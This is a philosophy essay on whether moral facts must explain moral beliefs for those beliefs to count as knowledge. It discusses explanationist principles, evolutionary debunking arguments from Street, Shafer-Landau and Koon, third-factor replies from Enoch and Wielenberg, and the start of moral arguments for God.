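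Davies then asks what "seeing" the conclusion could be. If seeing is knowing or understanding that Jones made $2, it cannot explain Smith's belief, because Smith does not know this before he believes it. If seeing is the act of drawing the conclusion, the profit explains that act no better than it explains the belief. And if seeing is something else, the only reason to think it exists is that explanationists need it.

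This criticism seems right. An explanationist could point out that Jones's purchases and sales explain both his profit and, because Smith knows about them, Smith's belief. But the profit and the belief having a common explanation is not the same as the profit explaining the belief.

Davies adds cases that do not depend on deduction. A man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building and believes that it is now in the basement. He is right and seems to know it, but the bag's being there does not explain his belief. Bogardus and Perrin could say he knows only that, unless something strange has happened, the bag is in the basement, but it is hard to believe that ordinary knowledge is so limited. Someone who saw a slave ship leave harbour yesterday can know that its captain is wronging people today, although nothing happening on board today explains her belief.

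Davies also doubts that believing something because it is true is always enough for knowledge. He discusses Gualtiero Piccinini's version of the whispering game, in which one person mishears a message and the next person's mistake happens to restore it. Bogardus and Perrin distinguish two possibilities:

- If the two players would always reverse each other's mistakes, the second one gains knowledge. They compare this to a photographic negative, which reverses the tones of a scene before printing reverses them again.
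- If the players scramble messages at random, the original message does not explain what the second player ends up believing, and he does not know.

Davies replies that Piccinini's case fits neither description. The mishearings need not be random, since each may have a definite cause, but the players have no general tendency to correct each other. The truth then explains the final belief, but that belief is still not knowledge. Una would be in the same position if her grandfather's and father's mistakes about slavery had cancelled out. Explanationism seems to imply that she knows slavery is wrong if her great-grandmother knew it, however lucky the two mistakes were.

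### Lutz's "becausal" condition

Smith's sum and the sunrise involve beliefs that people infer from other things they know. An explanatory requirement might still hold for beliefs that they do not infer. Lutz proposes that someone has non-inferential knowledge of p only if there is a direct explanatory connection between p and the mental states on which she bases her belief. He means states, such as experiences, that she could be in even if p were false. When a woman sees a cat on a mat, the cat causes her visual experience, and she bases her belief on that experience. If the cat had somehow caused the belief without causing the experience, she would not know that it was there.

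Lutz calls this condition "becausal" rather than causal because some explanations do not involve causes. For example, a statue exists because a lump of clay has a certain shape, but the lump does not cause the statue.

His main example in favour of the condition is Connie, whom a stage hypnotist has disposed to believe, whenever a bell rings, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. The hypnotist picked the claim at random and thinks it is false. When the bell rings, Connie forms the belief by a method that can produce no other, and the belief is necessarily true, so it is both safe and sensitive. But it is true only by accident. If the belief were about slavery instead of methane, she would be no closer to moral knowledge than Colin is.

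One could object that the hypnosis is part of Connie's method, and the hypnotist could easily have chosen a false claim. Lutz distinguishes how she acquired the method from the beliefs it produces. He agrees that it feels as though she could easily have been wrong, but thinks it feels that way because her belief has nothing to do with what methane is made of. A modalist can describe the method more broadly, so the example alone does not refute modalism. But the modalist will want to include the hypnosis largely because it breaks the connection between Connie's belief and the facts, which suggests that the connection is what matters.

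Alvin Goldman's 1967 causal theory of knowledge allows indirect connections everywhere, so a belief can be knowledge if something explains both the belief and the fact. Lutz objects that this requirement excludes nothing. If everything goes back to the Big Bang, then any belief shares a cause with any fact, including the beliefs in Gettier's cases. He thinks indirect connections are enough only when the person infers her belief from things she already knows, as people do when they predict the sunrise.

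### Korman and Locke's principle

Korman and Locke's principle concerns what people should do when they learn where their beliefs came from. In their first paper, they propose that someone should suspend a belief if she thinks it neither explains nor is explained by any facts about its subject. A woman who sees a fire in the grate and believes that smoke is coming out of the chimney does not have to suspend her belief under this principle. That smoke does not explain her belief, but she has seen smoke come out of chimneys before, and those facts do explain it. Neora has to suspend her belief because she thinks that no facts about a deity explain it.

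The principle does not undermine the moral knowledge of the farmhand who condemned the flogging, as long as he has never wondered whether wrongness explains anything. He could still lack knowledge under Lutz's condition, which depends on whether the explanatory connection exists, not on what he thinks about it.

David Killoren and others pressed Korman and Locke to say what counts as the subject of a belief. The belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is about both sunrises and tomorrow, and no facts about tomorrow explain it. If facts about every subject of a belief had to help explain it, people would have to give up their beliefs about the future. But the principle would be too weak if it required only facts about any one subject. Korman and Locke illustrate this with Nysha, who reads that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia and then learns that the author made it up. Some facts about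 Namibia still help to explain her belief, since the author could not have used the country's name unless somebody had named it.

A non-naturalist can use this, because Rosa's belief is about slavery as well as wrongness, and facts about slavery certainly help to explain it. If that is enough, she passes the test even if wrongness explains nothing. To exclude her, Korman and Locke would have to say why wrongness is the subject that counts, but they admit in their later paper that they see no principled way to choose among a belief's subjects.

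Korman and Locke therefore propose instead that a person's belief is defeated if she is not entitled, given everything else she ought to believe, to think that the facts she treats as her reasons support it. Past sunrises support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the words in Nysha's book no longer support anything about butterflies, because she knows that the author invented them. Korman and Locke still regard the new principle as explanationist, on the grounds that a person treats a fact as a reason only if she is responding to it, and is responding to it only if it helps to explain her belief.

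Rosa treats the floggings and the separated families as reasons to condemn slavery. But Korman and Locke use "support" strictly, so that it excludes inferences that depend on a substantial background assumption. In their example, the fact that there is a proton in a cloud chamber supports the belief that there is a streak there only together with the claim that protons leave streaks. Presumably, the fact that slavery separates families likewise supports Rosa's belief only together with a moral claim, perhaps that it is wrong to separate families for profit. The principle then applies to that claim, and eventually to whichever moral beliefs she does not infer from others. A non-naturalist may be better able to answer this principle than the first, because Korman and Locke allow that people may be entitled to believe some things without evidence. But she would have to show that this entitlement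 covers basic moral beliefs and does not cover Neora's belief in the deity.

### Which moral realists can supply the link

According to Korman and Locke, three kinds of moral realist can still say that moral facts explain moral beliefs. Some identify moral facts with natural facts, some think God made human moral faculties reliable, and some think people grasp moral facts by something like perception.

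Ethical naturalists have the easiest task. Suppose that slavery's wrongness consists in its frustrating people's deepest needs. Rosa condemned slavery because she read about people whose needs it had frustrated, so its wrongness explains her belief that it is wrong. The farmhand's belief about the flogging has an even shorter explanation. But a naturalist has to identify the right natural fact. If Rosa was responding only to the slaves' pain, and what makes slavery wrong is their lack of freedom, then she was not responding to its wrongness.

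Theists can say that God knows the moral facts and ensured that people would come to believe them. The moral facts then help explain people's beliefs through God's plans, even if the facts have no direct influence on evolution.

Rationalists such as Bogardus and Perrin think that the mind grasps moral truths directly. Such a grasp would be the kind of link to the truth that Neora lacks. But they need to explain how it works. Saying that Rosa grasps the truth and the planter does not isn't enough, because Neora could also say that she grasps the truth about the deity.

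Some non-naturalists might appeal to concepts instead. Lutz accepts that people can know truths about how their concepts are related, because he thinks concepts partly make up their mental states. A truth about those concepts can therefore help to explain a mental state without causing it. If some moral truths hold because of the concepts involved, as Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue, people could know them in this way. Like Bedke, Lutz doubts that moral mistakes are conceptual mistakes. He adds that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau treat concepts as abstract, mind-independent objects, so facts about them could not be part of anyone's mental states.

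Other non-naturalists might say that wrongness causes moral beliefs. Lutz rules this out by defining a non-natural fact as one that cannot explain any observation. His definition is too narrow, because a philosopher could hold that no science studies wrongness and still think that it affects what people believe. Williamson sees no good reason to deny that an act's wrongness can cause someone to believe that it is wrong. He argues that if people's moral beliefs match the moral truth across a range of similar situations, then wrongness may be correlated with those beliefs in the way a cause is with its effects. But Connie's belief about methane also matches the truth in every situation in which the bell rings, and the composition of methane did not cause it. Williamson would need to show that Rosa's belief is connected to the wrongness of slavery in a way that Connie's is not connected to the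 composition of methane.

The explanatory requirement is therefore most damaging to non-naturalists who accept that moral facts explain nothing. They might offer a third-factor account, on which some natural fact explains both a moral truth and people's belief in it, but neither Lutz nor Korman and Locke think that this connection is enough. Lutz's argument concerns only basic moral knowledge, so it leaves open whether people could infer moral truths from other things they know. But if none of their basic knowledge is moral, they would have to infer an "ought" from premises about what "is".

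## Defeat: whether the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs removes their warrant

A person can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Suppose the visitor to the widget factory sees by ordinary light that the widgets are red, and then someone she trusts tells her, mistakenly, that red lights are shining on them. She knew the widgets were red until she heard this, but she no longer knows it because she now has an undercutting defeater.

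If red lights really had been shining on the widgets, she would never have known their colour. Evolution might either prevent moral knowledge or take it away. If natural selection led people to condemn things whether or not they were wrong, perhaps nobody has ever known that slavery is wrong, not even abolitionists who died before Darwin published anything. Or perhaps those abolitionists did know, and only people who learn about evolution lose their knowledge. Most of the arguments in this debate concern this second possibility. A biology book could deprive an abolitionist of moral knowledge in much the same way as the mistaken report deprives the visitor of knowledge.

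### Darwin's bees and Street's boat

Darwin, in *Descent of Man* (1871), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience, though not necessarily a human one, once its intellect approached a human's. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder solution. Frances Power Cobbe feared that general acceptance of Darwin's theory would end human virtue. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue had so weak a basis.

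The bee-like women would be as sure of their duty as Rosa is of hers. If their consciences differ from hers only because their ancestors lived differently, it is hard to see why she should trust her own.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, develops this worry into an argument against moral realism and, more broadly, realism about value. She starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value, then asks whether that influence was related to the truth about what is valuable.

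If natural selection did not steer our evaluative judgements toward the truth, we would be like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. A realist who takes this view should conclude that most evaluative judgements are probably mistaken, a conclusion Street finds far-fetched.

Suppose instead that selection pushed people towards the truth. The natural explanation is that ancestors who could recognise what they had reason to do left more descendants. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account. On that account, the judgement that we should help those who have helped us links a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and it can do so whether or not it is true.

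Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, since it needs no evaluative truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire or a predator has an obvious advantage because either can injure a creature, but an irreducible moral truth cannot, so it is harder to see how noticing one would help. The adaptive link account also explains cases that are difficult for the tracking account, such as the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Street can say that those who favoured their own group had more surviving offspring. The tracking account seems unable to explain the tendency unless outsiders really do deserve worse treatment.

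Some realists still defend a tracking relation. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. Ethical naturalists have the best chance of explaining how recognising moral truths helped people survive. Street thinks this only postpones the problem, because a naturalist still has to explain how people with evolved attitudes managed to identify goodness with the right natural facts.

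Richard Joyce's argument begins with a pill that, as Shafer-Landau describes it, makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and forget that they took it. Someone who learns about the pill and cannot tell whether she has taken it loses her warrant for the belief, even though Napoleon did lose. Joyce thinks that learning about the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs may remove their warrant in the same way. He claims that people would have no moral concepts at all without natural selection, not that selection implanted particular verdicts. He adds that this explanation of why people have moral concepts does not require any moral belief to be true.

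### The evidence that selection shaped moral beliefs

Street's main evidence is a pattern in what people value. Across many cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return kindness, and that someone who harms them on purpose deserves shunning or punishment. Hardly anyone lives by the opposite judgements, though they are easy to state. Biologists can explain much of the pattern by kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they share one's genes, and by reciprocal altruism, in which animals gain by exchanging help. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some inclination to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

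In Street's view, selection directly shaped an unreflective tendency, older than moral belief, to feel that a situation calls for a certain response. This tendency then influenced people's considered judgements. She does not think that people inherit moral beliefs themselves. Whether someone accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends much more on culture and upbringing than on genes. She describes her evolutionary claims as speculation and her argument as conditional on them.

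Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, adds evidence that chance played a large part in the process. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated, while bonobos are far more peaceful and are led by coalitions of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but did not live on the bonobos' side. If the presence of gorillas could make so much difference, human beings might easily have ended up with very different moral instincts.

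All this makes it likely that selection influenced what people naturally care about, but it does not show that they hold their moral beliefs because those beliefs are useful. Shafer-Landau, citing Derek Parfit and Roger White, points out that an adaptive belief can have some other origin, and that the evidence about prehistoric events is thin. Parents may think they ought to feed their children because of inherited instincts, because every society that lasted taught this, or because it is fairly obvious to anyone who thinks about it.

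Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon distinguish several claims that people often confuse. They consider it relatively uncontroversial that some ingredients of moral thinking, such as certain emotions, evolved by natural selection, and they find fair evidence that a general capacity to think about norms also did. But they doubt that a specifically moral capacity is an adaptation, and they think debunking arguments need this strongest claim.

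Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that the weakest claim may be enough if the evolved ingredients include two assumptions behind nearly all ethics: that other people's interests count for something, and that people should sometimes do what they do not want to do and will not gain from. This is a fair reply, but it still needs evidence that selection explains why people accept those two assumptions, and that evidence seems weaker than the evidence that selection explains why they love their children.

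The simple story also explains views about slavery poorly, because opinion in Britain and the United States changed far too quickly between 1750 and 1900 for genetic change to be the reason. Selection may explain the sympathies and loyalties that Rosa and the planter both started with, but it can't fully explain why they disagree.

### Shafer-Landau's reconstruction

Debunkers rarely set out their arguments premise by premise, so Shafer-Landau does it for them in eleven steps, labelled D1 to D11. The steps up to D6 give a moral realist reason to distrust moral thinking:

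- **D1.** If moral realism is true, and evolution has thoroughly shaped people's moral faculties so that they favour some moral beliefs over others, it would be a massive coincidence if those faculties were reliable.
- **D2.** If their reliability would be a massive coincidence, and nothing independent confirms it, there is decisive reason to think they are unreliable.
- **D3.** Nothing independent confirms it.
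- **D4.** So if moral realism is true, and evolution has shaped moral faculties in this way, there is decisive reason to think they are unreliable.
- **D5.** Evolution has shaped them in this way.
- **D6.** So if moral realism is true, there is decisive reason to think moral faculties are unreliable.

The remaining steps lead from distrust to a lack of knowledge:

- **D7.** If people have access to decisive reasons of this kind, those reasons defeat any warrant their moral beliefs might have.
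- **D8.** People do have access to them, since the argument itself supplies them.
- **D9.** So if moral realism is true, moral beliefs are unwarranted.
- **D10.** If moral beliefs are unwarranted, nobody has moral knowledge.
- **D11.** So if moral realism is true, nobody has moral knowledge.

Debunkers need the phrase in D1 about favouring some beliefs over others, because their argument works only if selection affected which moral conclusions people reach. Evolution also produced brains that can do chemistry, but nobody thinks this discredits chemistry, since evolution presumably did not push anyone towards particular opinions about acids.

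Shafer-Landau does not challenge anything from D7 onwards, so he accepts that realists are in serious trouble if D6 is true. He finds D2 and D3 plausible, though he later suggests how D3 might be false. He disputes D1 and D5. He also thinks that the burden of proof lies with the debunker. Even debunkers admit that beliefs such as Rosa's start out with a great deal of warrant, so the realist only has to show that the case against the reliability of moral faculties is not good enough, without proving that selection made them reliable.

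The evolutionary argument (D8) cannot take away warrant from someone who has no access to it, such as a farmhand who has never heard of natural selection.

### Beliefs that selection may not explain

If people could identify well-supported moral beliefs that did not come from selection, they could use them to check the rest. Michael Huemer's formal principles look like good candidates, because accepting them seems to have offered no particular evolutionary advantage. One is that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. But a planter can accept all these principles and go on buying slaves, and Shafer-Landau doubts that they could justify any substantive moral conclusion, even when combined with all the non-moral facts.

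He therefore looks for beliefs with more content that do not seem adaptive. His examples include compassion for vulnerable strangers, concern for distant peoples and future generations, kindness to small animals and telling powerful people unwelcome truths. An abolitionist who risked her life for people she would never meet did not obviously help to spread her genes. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene also look for untainted beliefs, but they favour utilitarian intuitions, such as that it is bad when someone is killed. That choice seems poor because, as Shafer-Landau points out, hardly anything is more adaptive than a strong aversion to death.

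A debunker can answer that selection indirectly produced the unadaptive beliefs. Sympathy and a readiness to exchange favours helped our ancestors, and sympathy sometimes extends to strangers. Shafer-Landau accepts that this may be so, but he wants evidence for each belief. He says that if the debunker insists that every moral belief, useful or not, must have some evolutionary source, the theory risks becoming untestable.

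The debunker could also make a weaker claim than D5. Perhaps people must suspend judgement if there is a reasonable chance that selection has distorted their moral thinking. Shafer-Landau grants a reasonable chance that selection has had a thorough influence. He replies that this matters only if such an influence would make reliability a coincidence, which brings the debunker back to D1.

### Correcting the course by reflection

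Street considers the objection that people can reflect on the values they inherit, and so perhaps correct for the influence of natural selection. She agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but in her view it always assesses some evaluative judgements by means of others. If natural selection has distorted all of these judgements, the ones used to correct the rest are distorted too.

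Other critics develop the point by tracing moral reasoning back to its sources. Suppose Rosa's society condemns slavery because earlier generations thought it over. Those generations must have relied on some moral starting points, which they inherited or learned from people who had starting points of their own. The critics say this chain eventually ends in beliefs that people held because the beliefs were useful.

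Shafer-Landau replies that a force can influence people's beliefs without controlling them. Abolitionists in the American South and campaigners for women's suffrage overcame the pressures of their time and place. Debunkers have not shown that evolutionary pressures are harder to overcome than cultural ones. An inherited inclination leaves a person free to weigh reasons, unlike a pill that implants a belief and bypasses her judgement altogether.

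Rosa's reasoning partly supports both sides. Suppose she starts from the belief that her children's suffering matters. She then reads that enslaved mothers grieved for their children as she would for hers, and she can find no difference that would make their grief matter less. By reflecting, she has reached a conclusion well beyond anything that selection directly favoured. But her starting belief is the kind that kin selection would explain, and if it had no warrant, treating like cases alike would not give her conclusion any.

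Street's answer therefore depends on her assumption that selection had no connection with evaluative truth. If people's first beliefs were mostly true, they could use them to find and remove many of the false ones. The appeal to reflection is a good reply to the claim that evolution has trapped people in their ancestors' opinions, but it needs an explanation of why the first beliefs were reliable.

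### Whether the argument proves too much

Shafer-Landau concludes that if the evolutionary argument discredits moral beliefs, it discredits perceptual beliefs too. Natural selection shaped eyesight as well as conscience, and human beings form only a tiny proportion of the possible perceptual beliefs. If people had to set aside all their perceptual beliefs before checking whether their senses were reliable, they would have no evidence to use.

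A debunker will say that perception differs from moral judgment because mistakes about leopards can be fatal. Shafer-Landau answers that people know this only because they have seen what leopards do. If they may rely on some perceptual beliefs to show that perception is reliable, they should also be allowed to rely on some moral beliefs to show that moral judgment is reliable.

The comparison with perception helps the realist less than it first appears to. When people use their senses to study the origin of eyesight, they find that it evolved to give them accurate information. Biologists who study the origin of morality mostly describe it as a means of cooperation, and they explain it without appealing to moral truth. Perception could have failed this test, since biology might have shown that eyesight evolved to produce comforting illusions. Moral thinking passes a similar test only if someone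 can show how what was useful is connected to what is right.

Mathematics may be a better companion for ethics. Numbers do not seem to cause anything, yet people know that 7 + 5 = 12. So if D1 rests on the idea that beliefs are reliable only when the relevant facts cause them, it also threatens mathematics and much of philosophy. Shafer-Landau thinks a realist could use this comparison to answer D3. If people grasp basic moral truths with the same ability they use to see that nothing can be red and green all over, the success of that ability elsewhere would be independent evidence for the moral beliefs it produces. He admits that nobody has yet shown that people use the same ability in both cases. The bee-like women might also think their sacred duty was obvious on reflection, so the proposal needs a way to tell real insight from instinct.

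Another objection is that the debunking argument undermines itself. It relies on a principle about when people should give up beliefs, and evolution may well have shaped people's sense of what counts as a good reason for a belief. If so, perhaps nobody is entitled to rely on the principle. Koon replies that biologists know very little about how people acquired their standards of good reasoning, so nobody can yet debunk those standards.

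He also gives the example of Eric, who has just formed some new moral opinions when he learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all his judgements about what he should do or believe. Eric concludes that he should suspend judgement about his new opinions. But that conclusion is itself a judgement about what he should believe, so he cannot trust it either. It would be absurd for him to decide that his moral opinions are therefore safe, when he has even more reason to be unsure of everything.

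This seems right, since doubts about reasoning do not restore anyone's moral knowledge. But they make the debunking argument harder to accept, because it may threaten realism about good reasoning as well as about morality. Koon thinks it probably will, and he is prepared to accept this.

### Calibrationism

Most people will feel surer that slavery is wrong than of any premise in an eleven-step argument. They may conclude that one of the premises must be false, even if they cannot say which. Koon answers with a case in which Alex's colleague tells him that she has put a drug in his coffee. The drug has no effect on half of those who take it and gives the other half vivid hallucinations of geese. On the way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He would be foolish to reason that he can plainly see the geese, so he cannot be hallucinating. However vivid they look, he should not believe that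 they are there.

Koon calls what the colleague told Alex higher-order evidence, because it is about how well Alex can judge and not about geese. He defends calibrationism, the view that people should give up beliefs when their higher-order evidence indicates that the source is unreliable. The view includes an independence requirement: when evidence calls a source into question, nobody may use what comes from that source to decide whether to trust it. Koon's own debunking argument goes as follows:

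1. There is good reason to think that selection favoured people's moral sense mainly because it helped them cooperate, and not because it gave them true moral beliefs.
2. If moral realism is true, this suggests that the moral sense is unreliable, unless some more trustworthy source confirms what it tells people.
3. No other source can confirm it.
4. If the independent evidence suggests that the moral sense is unreliable, moral beliefs lose their justification.
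5. So if moral realism is true, moral beliefs lose their justification.

Reading did not evolve to give people true beliefs either, since writing is too recent. But a person can check a friend's reading by writing a note and listening to the friend read it aloud. Koon thinks moral judgement has no comparable check.

To show that evolutionary history can matter, he imagines explorers who meet an alien people much like us. The aliens' planet has large areas that nobody may enter, and when the explorers ask why, the aliens say that these areas are obviously forbidden. The explorers find lead deposits there and work out that the lead was once radioactive thorium. Radiation from the thorium would have altered the genes that the aliens passed on, so selection favoured genes for staying away. Once the aliens learn this, it seems, they should stop believing that they have a duty to keep out.

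The case is persuasive, and it refutes the view that a belief's evolutionary origin can never matter. The aliens are not a perfect match for Rosa, because they can defend their belief only by saying that it is obvious, while she can point to floggings and families torn apart. But those facts support her conclusion only if she is right to think that they matter morally, and Koon would ask where she got that idea.

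Katia Vavova argues that a person needs some idea of what the true moral beliefs are like to discover that evolved ones differ from them. Someone who has to set aside everything she believes about morality therefore cannot tell whether she is likely to be wrong.

Koon replies with another example. A physicist hands Pete a clicking box and says that it detects morphic resonance fields. Pete then learns from the manufacturer that the box is a metronome that failed to keep time. He should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he has no idea what morphic resonance fields are. Koon explains this by a general rule that things suited to one job are usually useless for another job picked at random, just as the heart pumps blood well but cannot do arithmetic.

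The rule would apply to morality if a faculty that helps people live together had been randomly assigned the task of finding out how to treat people. Koon says that only moral intuition suggests a connection between living together and how to treat people, so a realist may not appeal to that connection here. But part of the connection may come from the concept of morality, as it would if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right that some moral truths are conceptual. Even the much weaker claim that morality has something to do with how people affect one another would make the moral sense less like a metronome used as a field detector. That claim would not settle which actions are wrong or fully answer the argument.

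The independence requirement is also open to question, and Koon considers it the least secure part of his case. Thomas Kelly holds that people should respond to their total evidence, including the evidence that calibrationists want them to set aside. On a view like Kelly's, the fact that slavery seems so plainly wrong could still give Rosa some reason to believe that it is wrong after she learns about evolution.

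### Enoch on survival and value

Third-factor accounts try to supply the missing connection. David Enoch calls the match between moral beliefs and moral truths a pre-established harmony, as when a clockmaker sets two clocks to the same time and they agree without affecting each other. His account applies most easily to the belief that it is good for parents to feed their hungry children:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
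2. So behaviour that promotes survival is good to that extent.
3. Feeding a hungry child promotes survival, so it is good.
4. Parents who thought it good to feed their children were more likely to do so, and more of their children lived to have children of their own.
5. Selection therefore favoured a tendency to believe something that is in fact true.

The effect of food on survival explains why feeding the child is good and, through selection, why parents believe it is good. The goodness itself doesn't have to cause anything. If the account works, D1 is false, because the agreement between belief and truth is not a coincidence.

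Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, uses pleasure and pain in place of survival. He considers the claim, as Shafer-Landau reports it, that pleasure is good and pain bad. He argues that one side of Street's dilemma is harmless if this claim is true, and that the other side is harmless if it is false. If it is true, creatures that judge accordingly will leave more descendants and will also be right. If it is false, people are presumably wrong about a great deal, and a realist should simply admit it. In either case, evolution has not added to the realist's difficulties. The argument is ingenious, but it is little help to Rosa, who wants to know which of the two cases is hers.

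Enoch's account also covers less than it may seem to, because morality concerns more than the survival of one's own children, and selection does not favour everyone's survival equally. A raiding party that enslaved its neighbours might have left more descendants than a peaceful band. Selection could then have favoured the belief that it is permissible to enslave outsiders. The premise that survival is good doesn't make that belief true, since the neighbours' survival is good as well. So a belief about slavery, the subject on which Rosa and the planter disagree, could have helped its holders reproduce even though it was false.

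Enoch admits that the match between evolved moral beliefs and moral truths is imperfect but thinks it is close enough to avoid scepticism. He could add that people have used reflection to extend their concern from kin to strangers. On his account, reflection can correct our evolved starting points because they are partly true. Critics object that there may be many values that selection never led anyone to notice. If so, people could be unknowingly doing great harm to things that matter more than survival.

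Some critics also say that Enoch is committed to judging every action by how much survival it produces. This objection seems weaker, because he says that survival is good, which leaves room for other goods, such as freedom. But then he must explain how people know about those other goods.

### Wielenberg on rights

Erik Wielenberg's account concerns beliefs about rights and suits Rosa's case much better. Suppose an enslaved man believes that he has a right that nobody should injure him:

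1. If there are rights at all, any creature with certain mental faculties has them.
2. Those faculties are the ones a creature needs to form beliefs about its rights, or closely related ones.
3. Natural selection gave this man those faculties.
4. So he can believe that he has rights, and, if anyone has rights, he does.

The same faculties make him able to hold the belief and make it true. He is a little like someone who thinks "I am thinking", which nobody can think falsely. If Wielenberg is right, the belief does not need a lucky coincidence to be true, even though selection favoured those faculties for some other reason.

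According to Shafer-Landau, Wielenberg regards the first step as a conceptual truth. It is plausible, but planters denied it or found ways around it. The account also guarantees only that a thinker has some rights, not that he is correct about which ones. A planter believes that he has a right to own other people, but his ability to think so does not make it true or prevent him from believing falsely that the people he owns have no rights. To explain why the enslaved man is correct and the planter is not, Wielenberg needs a more specific claim about which rights a thinking creature has.

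Wielenberg's account has wider gaps outside the subject of rights. Many people think it wrong to torment a dog, which has no beliefs about rights. They also think that they owe more to their friends than to strangers, and that a life of love is better than one of isolation and greed. Having the faculties to think about rights does not make any of these beliefs true. Critics conclude that the account fails. It would fail as a complete theory of moral knowledge, but if it worked even for a few rights, some moral beliefs would keep their warrant despite the evolutionary argument. People could then use those beliefs to check others, as Shafer-Landau proposed.

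### Whether third-factor accounts assume what is in dispute

Enoch starts from the claim that survival is good, and Wielenberg from the claim that anyone with certain faculties has rights. Both claims are moral, or close to it. Enoch and Wielenberg may therefore seem to be relying on the very ability the debunker has questioned, the ability to recognise moral truths.

Shafer-Landau, a realist himself, thinks the charge is partly right. He draws an analogy with someone too dizzy from spinning to trust her sense of direction. She cannot restore her confidence by noting that west feels as if it is on her left, and needs something else, such as a landmark. In his view, a person who has seen what is wrong with the debunking argument may use moral beliefs freely, but someone who finds it convincing, or is undecided, may not use them to defend her moral faculties.

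Folke Tersman defends the accounts. He argues that if nobody could use any belief of a certain kind to show that beliefs of that kind are reliable, scepticism would spread far beyond ethics, including to the senses.

The reply to Tersman relies on a distinction, which Koon takes from Vavova, between lacking independent evidence that a faculty is reliable and having evidence that it is unreliable. Nobody has independent evidence that the senses as a whole are reliable, but this doesn't remove the warrant of perceptual beliefs. Alex's position is worse because he has been told about the drug. Debunkers say that people who learn how morality evolved are in Alex's position, so their argument requires much less than Tersman fears.

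This answers Tersman only if evolution provides evidence of unreliability, as the drug does for Alex. The colleague told Alex how often the drug causes hallucinations, but biology provides no such error rate for the moral sense. Evolution favoured cooperation, and the two sides disagree about whether such a process would lead people away from moral truth.

Even so, a moral premise that explains why selection led to true moral beliefs can't be enough, because Koon's aliens could find one too. They might say that land which once held thorium is forbidden, and that selection therefore led them to a true belief. Their premise would perfectly explain the match between their belief and the truth, and it would probably seem obvious to them, but it wouldn't convince anyone else. Enoch needs to say why "survival is good" is better justified than "thorium land is forbidden". He can point out that his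 premise survives reflection and fits with many other things people value. Koon will answer that those other values come from the same moral sense.

Disagreement could be a further problem for third-factor accounts, and both Tersman and Michael Klenk have discussed the two together. If thoughtful people began to deny that survival is good, Enoch could hardly keep treating it as a harmless assumption. Very few people deny it, but many once denied that every thinking person has a right to be free, so a version of Wielenberg's account that included this right would be more vulnerable to disagreement.

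Third-factor accounts therefore show that someone who still has warrant for thinking survival is good can consistently accept everything biologists say about selection, but they cannot restore that warrant to anyone who has lost it. So whether evolution defeats moral beliefs depends largely on whether it gives people positive evidence against their moral faculties, and the case for that is weaker than the stories about drugs and metronomes suggest.

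### Knowledge, justification or realism

Koon directs his argument against justification but says that it would work as well against warrant or knowledge. Shafer-Landau likewise means his remarks about warrant to apply to justification. Treating the two together makes sense when people actually have the defeater. Once Alex knows about the drug, he is no longer justified in believing that the geese are there, so he does not know that they are, even if the belief is true. But if evolution had cut the connection between moral beliefs and moral truths without anyone noticing, people might be justified in their moral beliefs and still have no moral knowledge.

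The argument would supply an undercutting defeater, which leaves open whether slavery is permissible. The defeater would affect the planter's belief as much as Rosa's, so both would have to suspend judgement.

People would have to give up their moral knowledge only if moral realism is true, and Street thinks they should give up realism instead. She favours constructivism, on which the truth about a person's reasons depends on what that person would judge after making all their evaluative judgements consistent with one another. If evaluative truth depends on people's attitudes, it doesn't matter that selection shaped those attitudes, because there is no separate truth for them to miss. For the same reason, Street's argument does not apply to Peter Railton's ethical naturalism. On his account, roughly, what is good for someone is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed.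 A change in her attitudes could therefore change what is good for her, so Street does not count the account as realism.

Shafer-Landau doubts that constructivists can avoid the debunking argument so easily. They have to know which way of getting from attitudes to moral truths is correct, and evolution may have influenced their views about that too. Also, if moral truth depends on a person's own attitudes, a planter whose judgements all fit together might have had no reason to free the people he enslaved. Some people will find that less likely than a mistake in the debunking argument.

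Koon goes further than Street and suggests that morality may be an illusion that helped people's ancestors cooperate. Some theists instead use the debunking argument as evidence for God. Shafer-Landau remains a realist and rejects D1 and D5. His position looks strongest for the belief that slavery is wrong, because the evidence that selection produced that belief is poor, and many people came to hold it by listening to people they were instinctively inclined to ignore.

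## The argument that moral knowledge is evidence for God

A theist can accept much of the evolutionary argument and draw a different conclusion from it. She can agree with Street that unguided evolution would probably have left people without knowledge of objective moral truths, but argue that because Rosa does know that slavery is wrong, evolution was probably guided. How good this argument is depends on what the theist claims about God, and people often confuse several different claims.

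### Three claims about God and moral knowledge

1. Nobody can know moral truths without believing in God.
2. Nobody could know moral truths if God did not exist.
3. God's existence would explain moral knowledge better than naturalism does.

If the first claim were true, an atheist who had read everything Rosa has read, and reasoned just as well, would not know that slavery is wrong. Leading defenders of moral arguments for God reject that claim. Crummett and Swenson say that naturalists obviously have moral knowledge, and William Lane Craig denies that anyone needs theism to recognize what is good or obligatory. If God gave people a reliable conscience, atheists have one too.

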